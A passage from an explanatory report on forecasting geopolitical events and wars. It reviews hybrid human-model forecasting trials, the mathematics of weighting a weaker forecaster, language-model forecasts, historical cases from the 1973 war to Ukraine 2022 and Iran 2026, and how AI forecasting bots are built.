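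*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb Research, 2022) lists further problems. The analysts' market had few traders, and thin markets tend to do worse than well-weighted polls. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results of many, although several others came within 2% of it. So the 34.7% advantage comes partly, and perhaps mostly, from the way the forecasts were pooled.

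It is still impressive that the volunteers, who had no secret information, matched analysts who did. The result is weaker evidence about expertise, because nobody knows whether the analysts were trading on questions in their own fields. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Arb found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

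Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the analysts' market with the intelligence services' ordinary written reports. Because the reports mostly used phrases like "likely" instead of numbers, five analysts who had not written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the result because the reports' measured accuracy depended heavily on who read them. The five readers had also given their own forecasts, and the accuracy of those forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they drew from the reports. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362.

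### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's second programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, asked whether models could improve on a crowd. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, report a randomised trial of one team's system, called SAGE, from April to November 2019. The trial had 398 questions on politics, economics, disease and natural events, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi that November. The team recruited 547 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each of them $20 a week to make at least five forecasts. It divided them at random into three groups:

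- 190 people saw charts of past data.
- 158 people saw the charts and a statistical model's forecast.
- 199 people saw both and could also change the model, the data it used, and the forecast.

The charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the 398 questions. The model was an ARIMA, which predicts a series of numbers from the series' recent values and the model's recent errors. The control group was 538 other people from the same recruitment pool. They worked on a different platform, run by another team, and saw neither charts nor model forecasts.

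SAGE then pooled the human forecasts and added the models' forecasts. It gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a data series, and the weight of four on other questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the best SAGE method scored 0.3065 and the best method using only the control group scored 0.3398. SAGE's score was about 10% lower, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. Each method was the best of many, which makes both scores look better than they should.

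Benjamin and colleagues then rebuilt the gain one step at a time:

| Step | Share of the gain so far |
|---|---|
| Pool the control group's forecasts by SAGE's rule | 31% |
| Add SAGE's own 547 forecasters to the pool | 97% |
| Add the models' forecasts to the pool | 100% |

Nearly all the gain came from pooling forecasts from more people and combining them with a better rule. That rule pushed forecasts towards the extremes less than the control's did, especially early in the season. Extremizing had been one of the winning methods in the earlier tournaments, so the best amount of it seems to vary with the crowd.

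The models may have contributed more than the last 3%, because 357 of the 547 people added in the second step could see a model's forecast. On questions the strongest model covered, pools of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than pools of people who could not. Adding the model's forecast at the pooling stage improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Benjamin and colleagues call the models key to the improvement, but their breakdown does not support so strong a claim.

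Seeing a model did not help the typical forecaster. The median forecaster in each of the three SAGE groups did worse than the median forecaster in the control group. At the 25th percentile, where the better forecasters are, the group that saw the ARIMA forecast did better than the control group, especially on questions with charts. This group's scores also varied the most, which would be expected if some people used the forecast well and others badly. Letting people adjust the model made no clear difference. Earlier research had suggested that people trust an algorithm more when they can change it, but the participants very rarely did so.

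The models and the people were close in accuracy. On 153 questions with a full set of forecasts, the ARIMA model beat the average human forecast, and so did the average of ARIMA and a method that gives recent values the most weight. Both were slightly less accurate than the best pool of people who had seen no model. More complicated models, including a neural network, did worse.

A few terrible forecasts account for part of the models' deficit, and many of those came from bad data. The OECD and OPEC, for example, revise their past figures when they publish new ones. Benjamin and colleagues say they should have covered fewer questions and spent more time checking each one. Their rules also forbade tuning a model by hand and sometimes gave them only hours to prepare for a new data source. An analyst with weeks to build a model for one country's inflation would probably do better.

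The team looked for features of the questions or the data that would show in advance which questions to leave to the model, and found no clear pattern. Near the end, with more results to learn from, a random forest did slightly better than chance at picking out the model forecasts that would beat the best human pool. It ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

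Models were more useful for saving labour. When the researchers removed forecasters at random, to imitate a crowd spread over more questions, the pooled score worsened much less if the pool included models. Choosing people well saved even more labour. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly dropped the worst performers and stopped collecting forecasts on popular questions once a consensus had formed. The score improved from 0.397 to 0.375 with only 38% of the forecasts, a larger gain in accuracy than adding models at the pooling stage produced.

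### When a worse forecaster improves a better one

Averaging human and model forecasts has also worked well in other fields. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch had managers and statistical models forecast catalogue sales and how many customers would redeem coupons. The average of the two was more accurate than either. Blattberg and Hoch thought the models were too consistent and the managers too flexible, so averaging offset both faults. In lens model terms, the managers must have known something useful that was not among the model's cues.

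Whether a second forecaster helps depends on its errors relative to the first one's, and the condition is simple to derive. Call the better forecast g, the worse one f, and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Let d = f − g be the disagreement between them, and e = g − y the better forecaster's error. A combined forecast that moves a fraction w of the way from g towards f has the error e + w·d. Its expected squared error is

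E[e²] + 2w·E[d·e] + w²·E[d²]

where E means the average over many questions. The first term is the better forecaster's own Brier score. The whole expression is lowest when

w = −E[d·e] / E[d²]

and the score then falls by E[d·e]² / E[d²]. The weight is positive if the worse forecaster tends to be higher than g when g is too low, and lower when g is too high. The worse forecaster can therefore be a good deal worse and still deserve some weight.

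Here is an invented example with a crowd and a model:

| Outcome | Crowd (g) | Model (f) | d | e | d·e | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 90% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| No | 30% | 10% | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| No | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Yes | 90% | 50% | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | | −0.09 | 0.54 |

The crowd's Brier score is 0.0675 and the model's is 0.1575, more than twice as bad. Combining them still improves on the crowd alone if the model gets less than a third of the weight. The best weight on the model is 0.09/0.54, or one sixth, which lowers the score to 0.0638, a 6% improvement. A plain average of the two would score 0.0788, which is worse than the crowd's score.

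In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weight from earlier questions. If there are few of those, the estimate may be wrong enough that combining the forecasts reduces accuracy instead of improving it. This is a good reason to start with a small weight on the worse forecaster.

Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, calculate how much a person's forecasts can improve an algorithm's. If the person's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, a plain average of the two forecasts beats the algorithm alone as long as the person's squared error is less than three times the algorithm's. With the best weights, adding a person whose squared error is ten times the algorithm's still reduces squared error by 9%.

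Combining a person's forecast with an algorithm's helps much less when their errors are correlated. If the person's squared error is six times the algorithm's and their errors are uncorrelated, the person should get a weight of 14%, which reduces the squared error by 14% compared with the algorithm alone. If the correlation is only 0.3, the right weight is under 5% and the reduction is 1%. Hong and colleagues expect algorithms to become more accurate partly by taking in the information that people use, so the algorithms' errors will also become more like people's. People would then add little on ordinary cases.

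They expect people to be more useful on unusual cases, such as Meehl's broken leg, where a person might take over from the algorithm completely. Suppose the algorithm's squared error is 10 on unusual cases and 1 on ordinary ones, while the person's is 1 on unusual cases and 4 on ordinary ones. Each correct takeover then lowers the squared error by 9, and each mistaken one raises it by 3. Taking over reduces the total error as long as more than one in four of the cases the person picks out are unusual. In practice these numbers are hard to get, because nobody knows how much better an analyst is on unusual cases until there have been many of them.

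Even a very good combination of forecasts may improve a Brier score only a little. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 40%, an analyst forecasts 30% and a model gives 50%. Each forecast has an expected score of 0.25. Their average, 40%, has an expected score of 0.24, so removing all of the avoidable error improves the score by just 4%. The 2% to 3% improvement from including models in SAGE's pooled forecasts may therefore be a larger share of the possible gain than it appears.

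### Language models as the weaker forecaster

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, applied this mathematics to 4,974 questions that already had a forecast. Most of those forecasts came from prediction markets and forecasting crowds, and the rest from statistical models of economic and other data. They added forecasts from four downloadable language models, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two of Meta's Llama models. They gave the models only the question, its date and its rules, with no ability to search the news. The models' training data ended at least a month before each forecast date.

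The best of the four models had a Brier score of 0.0946, which was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score of 0.0757 after a correction for their past miscalibration. By the formula above, a forecaster with that deficit should still get a positive weight if its errors have a correlation below about 0.89 with the better forecaster's. Combining the four models with the existing forecasts, using weights from earlier questions and a separate set for each source, lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

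The gain varied a lot by source:

| Existing forecast | Questions | Score before | Score with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold, a play-money market | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| INFER, a public forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical models of conflict events | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 |

The improvements on Manifold and INFER were statistically reliable. The gain on Polymarket was too small to distinguish from zero, and there were too few conflict questions to tell whether forecasts on them improved. The language models got the most weight where few people had taken part, averaging 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This is probably because a large crowd has already found most of the information a language model has. An analyst's question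 about a small country that nobody is betting on looks more like the questions with low participation.

Tiwari and colleagues also showed the models the existing forecast before asking for theirs. The models' own scores improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the amount they could add to the combined forecast fell by half, probably because they were partly copying. For the same reason, a ministry that wants to combine an analyst's forecast with a model's should ask for the analyst's before showing them the model's. In the SAGE trial, two of the three groups could see the model's forecast, and this did not make their pooled forecasts worse, so copying may do less harm among people.

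On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside as a check, the gain was similar (0.0023 compared with 0.0025), but the confidence interval included zero. The four models are also small and old by late 2026. The strongest AI forecasters, which can search the news, now score about as well as superforecasters, so one of them should probably get a much larger weight than 0.03 or 0.20. But it might read the same articles as the crowd and make the same mistakes, and then the best weight would depend on the correlation between its errors and the crowd's, which would have to be measured.

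## Cases that turned on judging a government's intentions

IARPA could score its forecasters on hundreds of questions. Forecasts of decisions to start a war can't be scored that way, because such decisions are rare and governments try hard to hide them. The few well-documented cases are more useful for studying how people reached a judgment, and why it failed, than for measuring how often a method works.

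### Egypt and Israel, 1973

Egypt and Israel fought four wars between 1948 and 1972, if the shelling and raids across the Suez Canal in 1969 and 1970 count as one. That record alone would have suggested about a 16% chance of another war each year, or a little over 1% each month. A model that relied heavily on past disputes, as Williford and Atkinson's does, would have ranked them among the world's most dangerous pairs of countries in 1973. It would have ranked them just as high in 1971 and 1972, when there was no war.

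Israel's military intelligence service, Aman, had a more specific theory, which Israelis later called "the Conception". It held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Much of the evidence came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who passed Egyptian documents to Israel. The theory described what Egypt's leaders thought in about 1971. President Anwar Sadat called 1971 the "year of decision", and Aman correctly predicted that he would not attack.

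In October 1972 Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons he had. His plan to cross the canal and hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles did not require long-range bombers. Aman's Conception was in effect a formula with one input, whether Egypt had such bombers, and Aman kept applying it after Sadat had stopped basing his decision on them. A parole formula is based on thousands of prisoners, so one man's change of mind hardly affects its accuracy, but the Conception was based on the reasoning of a single government.

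A false alarm in the spring made things worse. Marwan and other sources warned of an attack in May 1973. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought it very unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, took it seriously and ordered preparations that cost tens of millions of dollars. No attack came. Many historians think that Sadat had considered a date in May and postponed it, in which case the warning was accurate when it was given. But the episode strengthened Zeira's authority and weakened Elazar's.

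By early October Israel had these signs:

- King Hussein of Jordan had secretly warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack.
- Egypt was massing troops along the canal, officially for an exercise.
- Aerial photographs showed more Egyptian forces there than ever before.
- The Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

The Egyptian troops were weak evidence by themselves. By the account of Saad el-Shazly, then Egypt's chief of staff, the army had called up reservists and sent them home again about 20 times that year. An analyst who treated each call-up alike would have given this one about a 5% chance of leading to war. The evacuation was stronger evidence, because the Soviet Union did not evacuate families for every exercise. If an evacuation was 20 times as likely before a war as at other times, an invented figure, it would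 have raised the chance of war from 5% to about 51%. The true ratio may have been lower, because Sadat had expelled most of his Soviet military advisers in 1972 and the families might have been leaving over another quarrel. Even with a ratio of 5, the chance of war would have been about 21%.

The assessment that Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, issued on 5 October 1973 listed the signs of an offensive but concluded that the probability of war was low, because Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of power. Aman was using its theory of Egypt's intentions to dismiss evidence that should have tested the theory. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli historian of the war, writes that Eli Zeira, Aman's director, had not switched on special listening devices in Egypt and let his superiors believe that they were working and had picked up nothing.

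Some people read the signs correctly. Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence lieutenant at Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise was probably cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the reports on. At the end of May, the US State Department's intelligence bureau had judged war by autumn more likely than not if diplomacy stayed deadlocked. By October, though, the American agencies also thought an attack unlikely. Marwan warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, late on 5 October that war would start the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, several hours before the time he had given.

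### The Soviet index of 1979 to 1984

Unlike Israel's analysts, who missed a real attack, the KGB spent years looking for signs of one that never came. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main task was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. By the simplest base rate, the danger was very small. The United States had had nuclear weapons since 1945, and was the only country with them for the first four years, but had never used them against the Soviet Union.

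The search was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some of it was ordinary spying. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that gets secret records released, a February 1983 directive gave KGB stations abroad seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, such as finding out where leaders would shelter, how much blood was in the blood banks and what church leaders were doing. The Archive considers many of these signs very poor and a few, such as activity at missile depots, potentially good.

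A short list of reliable warning signs is better than a long list of unreliable ones. If each of 20 signs gives a false positive 10% of the time, independently of the others, a report has an 88% chance of containing at least one false positive. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for the British, said his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because headquarters had asked for them.

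The other part of the search was a statistical model, and a very odd one. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), described it from the accounts of American sources. The Board was a panel that advised the US president on intelligence. The KGB designed the model in the mid-1970s to measure what Soviet writers called the "correlation of forces", and put it into use in 1979. About 200 employees fed it data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget and workforce. The model combined 40,000 weighted items into one number for Soviet power, on a scale where American power was always 100:

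| Soviet score | Meaning, according to the Board |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior |

The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, reportedly received the results once a month.

The model could not meet Meehl's requirement of testing on new cases, because no nuclear power had ever made a surprise nuclear attack on another. Its designers also had only one war on which to base its 40,000 weights, since they reportedly chose items that they thought had decided the Second World War.

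The model's logic was no better, because it measured American power relative to Soviet power and the KGB assumed that a strong enough America would attack. American superiority had been far greater around 1950, yet the United States did not attack. The score could also fall for reasons unrelated to war. With Soviet power unchanged at 45, a 12.5% rise in American power would have lowered the score to 40 (45 divided by 1.125), even if the whole rise came from a booming computer industry.

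It is unclear how much this influenced Soviet decisions. A partly blacked-out passage of the Board's report mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plan based on the score. It suspected that the leaders were receptive to it because most of them had trained as engineers. Andropov was less sure than his orders suggest. He told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, then added, "Maybe I am wrong," in a conversation that the National Security Archive reproduces.

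### Was the 1983 war scare real?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how close it came to setting off a war, and RYaN is central to the argument.

In two estimates in 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded in strong terms that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine risk of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The Advisory Board rejected this in 1990. It concluded that the fear was probably genuine, that the Soviet Union had put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and that analysts had explained away the facts that did not fit. The National Security Archive supports the Board with Soviet documents, including warnings by the defence minister that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. It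 also says there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) makes the main case against, arguing that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, watched the exercise calmly. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, Miles also found that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise, which ran from 7 to 11 November. East German files on the project, which *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) introduces in translation, show the two services still building the system together. Some historians who have worked through such files say it became operational in 1984.

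The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Board was describing a computer model that its sources said was running by 1979, while Miles means a working system for warning of an attack, and the KGB could have had the model without a working warning system. Andropov's fear also doesn't depend on RYaN, since he expressed it before the system could have given him any information. The evidence against a near-war that week is fairly strong, but it is weaker against the claim that some Soviet leaders thought an American attack possible.

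The Board's criticism of the 1984 estimates matters whichever side is right. The Board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and weigh both how likely it was and how much damage would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Suppose analysts thought there was a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was genuine, that dismissing a genuine fear would do 100 units of harm, and that taking propaganda seriously would do 5. The expected harm would be 20 (0.2 × 100) from dismissing the fear and 4 (0.8 × 5) from taking it seriously. Taking it seriously would be the better choice at any probability above about 5%.

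Aman's description of the chance of war as "low" in October 1973 had the same fault. A 10% chance of war is low, but it may well have been enough to justify calling up reserves. Zeira had also assured the army that it would have 48 hours' warning, so its plans depended on his being right.

### The signs that leaders and agencies use

The KGB's index measured strength, but the KGB treated it as a measure of intention. Keren Yarhi-Milo, an American political scientist, found a milder form of this habit in the West. In her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*, she used archives to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

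Theories of international politics suggested three kinds of evidence a careful observer would use to judge a rival's intentions: its weapons, its military doctrine, and costly actions such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Yarhi-Milo found that nobody used this evidence as the theories predicted. Political leaders relied heavily on vivid events and their own impressions, especially from private meetings. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of weapons and forces, which they had large staffs to collect and knew how to interpret.

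Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through a series of summits, while the CIA, still watching Soviet weapons programmes, was slower to accept that Soviet aims had changed. Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa convinced Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that Moscow was expansionist, but Carter reached that view only after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

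Personal impressions misled Chamberlain and served Reagan well, and three cases are too few to show which outcome is more typical. Yarhi-Milo mainly studied which signs people relied on, not which signs predict best, but her findings give a reason to expect particular mistakes. An agency that counts weapons will notice a build-up, but the count will be much the same whether the build-up is for war, deterrence or bargaining. A leader who meets the other leader may learn something about intentions that can't be learned from counting weapons, but may also be deceived.

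### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back. When it did so again that autumn, the base rate for an invasion depended on what the forecaster counted. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia had invaded another country twice in 22 years, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, a rate of about 9% a year. If the forecaster counted only large Russian build-ups on Ukraine's border, one out of two had led to an invasion, but two cases are too few to give a meaningful base rate.

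No conflict model seems to have published a probability that Russia would invade Ukraine. VIEWS covered only Africa until 2021, when it was extended to the Middle East, according to the ViEWS technical report. A system like it would probably have forecast that the low-level war in eastern Ukraine, already years old, would continue. The VIEWS team writes in slides on the later model, "We underpredict onset cases."

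The case-specific information was unusually good. According to CSIS, Western agencies detected signs of a possible attack from late 2021 and published their conclusions, partly to deter Russia. They also passed the intelligence to Ukraine, where many officials struggled to believe it. By early December the press had reported an American assessment that Russia had plans for an invasion with 175,000 troops. The French government also had access to allied intelligence. In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right. He said the French had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be too great for Russia to try.

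A 2023 article, *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviews published forecasts by prominent outside experts and finds that most made the same argument, calling a full-scale invasion improbable largely because Russia stood to lose so much. A report for the Institute for the Study of War called an invasion "very unlikely", and scholars of Russia at leading universities and a former American ambassador to Ukraine also thought it improbable. The article's writers say they expected no invasion either. Researchers at German think tanks and universities, however, gave accurate warnings throughout the crisis.

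The experts predicted the costs correctly but misjudged how the Kremlin would weigh them. According to the article, Putin's government had grown steadily more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s, and it underestimated the sanctions and the Ukrainian resistance. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions, although many of the experts had predicted them.

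Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, described making the same error in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022). Asked in January whether Russia would invade, he had answered that it didn't make sense, "so probably not". He calls this mirror-imaging, which means assuming that other people see things as the forecaster does. The Advisory Board had used the same term in 1990 for American analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders thought like them.

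### The dated forecasts

Unlike the experts, the forecasting platforms gave numerical forecasts that can be scored. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the history of its crowd's forecast of a Russian invasion in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) adds figures from other sources, including the writer Richard Hanania and the play-money market Manifold. Clay Graubard, who ran a forecasting website, gave his figures in the interview with 80,000 Hours. The last column shows each forecast's Brier score, given that Russia invaded on 24 February.

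| Date | Forecaster | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| About 1 January 2022 | Graubard | 62% | 0.14 |
| 18 January | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| About 31 January | Metaculus | 44% | 0.31 |
| Early February | Graubard | 88% | 0.01 |
| 2 February | Hanania | 65% | 0.12 |
| 12 February | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| 14 February | Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
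| 19 February | Metaculus | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | Metaculus | 89% | 0.01 |

Five weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Metaculus crowd thought an invasion more likely than not, while many officials who had seen secret intelligence still did not. The crowd was not an independent source, because much of its forecast rested on intelligence that the American and British governments had decided to publish. The volunteers believed that intelligence roughly in proportion to the evidence, while other people dismissed it because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

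The wording of the questions also differed between platforms. INFER, the public forecasting site, counted an invasion only if at least 50,000 Russian troops entered Ukraine. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), the archived record of that question, gives a final forecast of 89% from 174 forecasters, but the question resolved on 28 February, so the figure may date from after the invasion. Astral Codex Ten rated Metaculus above Good Judgment's superforecasters, but said it was unclear how much of the difference was due to the wording.

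A formula did worse than the plain crowd at forecasting whether Russia would invade Ukraine. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* reports that at one point before the invasion the median forecast was 79%, while the site's own method, which gives more weight to people with good records, gave 65%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.04 and 0.12. One question is no reason to abandon a weighting method, but it shows that a good record on other subjects may help little in judging one man's intentions.

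Graubard's forecast was the best in the table, which he attributes to the time he spent on it, up to nine hours a day towards the end. He started from base rates, including Russia's earlier moves into eastern Ukraine, and then followed a few things he thought would decide the matter, such as whether Ukraine would grant autonomy to the separatist regions and whether the United States would make concessions on European security. He lowered his forecast in January when talks looked serious, and raised it again when they failed. By 20 or 21 February he was at 99% or 100%. De Neufville, who admired the forecast, thought this too confident, because there are always possibilities a forecaster hasn't thought of.

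De Neufville changed his mind in February, when he saw Russia move blood supplies and alter its rules on conscripts. Moving blood was a stronger sign than changes at the blood banks the KGB had watched, because a city's stocks rise and fall for many reasons, while an army seldom sends blood to a field camp for an exercise. He noted that a good bluff would include the blood. But few governments would pay for so complete a bluff, so moving it still suggested an attack.

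Several people who correctly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine misjudged how the war would go, and others made the opposite mistake. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and concluded that Putin was not foolish enough to try. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, expected both an invasion and a Ukrainian collapse within a week. Hanania also expected the invasion, but with far less resistance than there was. Luttwak understood the coming war better than Putin did, but he got Putin's decision wrong because he assumed Putin understood it too. To forecast a decision, an analyst needs to know what the decision-maker believes, including any false beliefs.

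Even this successful case included smaller false alarms. American officials had pointed to 16 February as a possible date for the attack, but none came that day. People who had doubted the warnings felt vindicated until Russia invaded on 24 February.

### The attack on Iran, February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the preceding two years, Israel had struck Iran in April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025, and the United States had joined the last of these attacks. One American attack in 24 months implies about a 0.7% chance of another in any five days. Counting Israeli attacks as well raises the chance to about 2%. A longer history would give much lower figures. The VIEWS list of the ten deadliest conflicts for 2026 did not include Iran.

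American forces had been gathering in the region while Iran and the United States negotiated. Israel had attacked Iran in June 2025 two days before a scheduled round of US-Iranian talks, so the negotiations were not a reliable sign that an attack would wait, though a forecaster might have taken them as one.

The best-documented forecasts come from Polymarket. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reports that on 23 February traders gave an American strike a 2% chance that day, 3% by the 24th, 6% by the 25th and 13% by the 27th. They had bet more than $372 million on the various dates. The 13% was many times the base rate, so traders were taking the danger seriously.

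Traders put the chance of a strike by the 27th at 13%. The attack came on the 28th, so the forecast earned a good Brier score of 0.02. If the same traders had put the chance of a strike by the 28th at, say, 16%, that forecast would have scored 0.71, even though their opinion would have been nearly the same.

The price of a contract for a date five days away is also a poor guide to what traders thought the government intended. If a strike was certain to come within 38 days and equally likely on each day, the chance of one in the first five days would be 5/38, or 13%. Traders who were certain of an attack could therefore have agreed on the same price as traders who thought an attack unlikely but expected any attack to come soon. The longer contracts, which ran to 30 June, would be a better test of whether the market had understood the decision to attack.

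The forecasting record for this case consists largely of market prices. Analysts wrote a great deal about Iran that month, but mostly without giving probabilities, so most of their forecasts cannot be scored. AI forecasters were already answering similar questions, but no well-documented AI probability from before the attack exists to compare with the market's.

Some of those prices may reflect inside knowledge. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026) reports that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million by buying "yes" in the hours before the attack. At an average price of 20 cents, that profit would take a stake of only $300,000. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reports that analysts flagged suspicious activity in the trading records, in a week when bets on geopolitics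 reached $425.4 million.

If insiders did trade, a sudden jump in price could be a broken-leg cue, a decisive fact that no model contains. The jump would come only hours before the attack, and the target could see it too. But the six accounts are known because they won. With so much money being bet, other new accounts may have made similar bets on earlier dates and lost, and nobody has a reason to write about those.

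### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

Selection bias affects every case in this section. The October 1973 war is famous because it surprised Israel, and Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine because so many people rejected a correct warning. Historians have far less reason to study crises in which analysts correctly forecast no attack, although these are by far the most common.

Suppose an agency watches 200 crises, 10 of which end in an attack. It warns of 7 of the 10 attacks and also raises an alarm in 40 of the 190 crises that end peacefully. Its hit rate is 70%, and 15% of its warnings (7 of 47) are correct. Historians then write only about the three attacks it missed, two that it foresaw and one especially dangerous false alarm. A reader of their books would estimate a hit rate of 40% (2 of 5), which is much too low, and would think 67% of the warnings (2 of 3) were correct,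 which is much too high.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. Zeira dismissed the warnings in May 1973 and again in October, for much the same reasons, and only the second decision ruined his reputation. A method that was right in one famous case may have been wrong in many lesser-known ones. Anyone who had trusted the Conception from 1970 would have been right every month until October 1973, the same record as a forecast of no change.

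Some alarms cannot be classified as true or false even with hindsight, because the response to them may have changed what the other government did. Elazar's preparations in May 1973 might have influenced Sadat's decision to wait, and the Americans published their intelligence in 2022 partly in the hope of deterring Putin from invading. If he had called off the invasion, the warnings would look like a false alarm, and the experts who had called an invasion irrational would seem to have been right.

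A fair test would begin with a list of crises chosen without regard to how they ended, such as every case in which a state massed a certain number of troops near a rival's border. It would also need the probabilities that forecasters gave at the time. Forecasting platforms now save these automatically, including for crises that come to nothing, though there have been few such crises since the platforms began. Intelligence agencies have decades of warnings on file, but most are secret and expressed in words rather than probabilities.

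## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

The two main tests of AI forecasters against people are the contests Metaculus has run since 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Both record forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so they avoid the selection bias that comes from judging forecasters by famous crises.

### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters consist of an ordinary language model and a "scaffold". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. The simplest ones belong to 65 bots that Metaculus runs itself to compare language models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* prints the prompt they share. On a yes-or-no question, a bot works like this:

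1. It searches for recent news about the question and summarises it.
2. The model reads the question, the exact conditions for a "yes", and the summary.
3. It writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be "no" and one way it could turn out to be "yes".
4. It gives a probability. The prompt reminds it that good forecasters lean towards the status quo.
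5. The bot makes the forecast five times and submits a pooled figure.

Competitors build more elaborate versions. Cassi AI, whose system led the AI entries on ForecastBench in July 2026, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for each, and discards stale or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, also takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle the question. Some builders then adjust the pooled forecast, for example by extremizing it (moving it closer to 0 or 100 percent), but they disagree about whether that helps.

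Scaffolds used to add little. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but its best came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Letting a model reason for longer also helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

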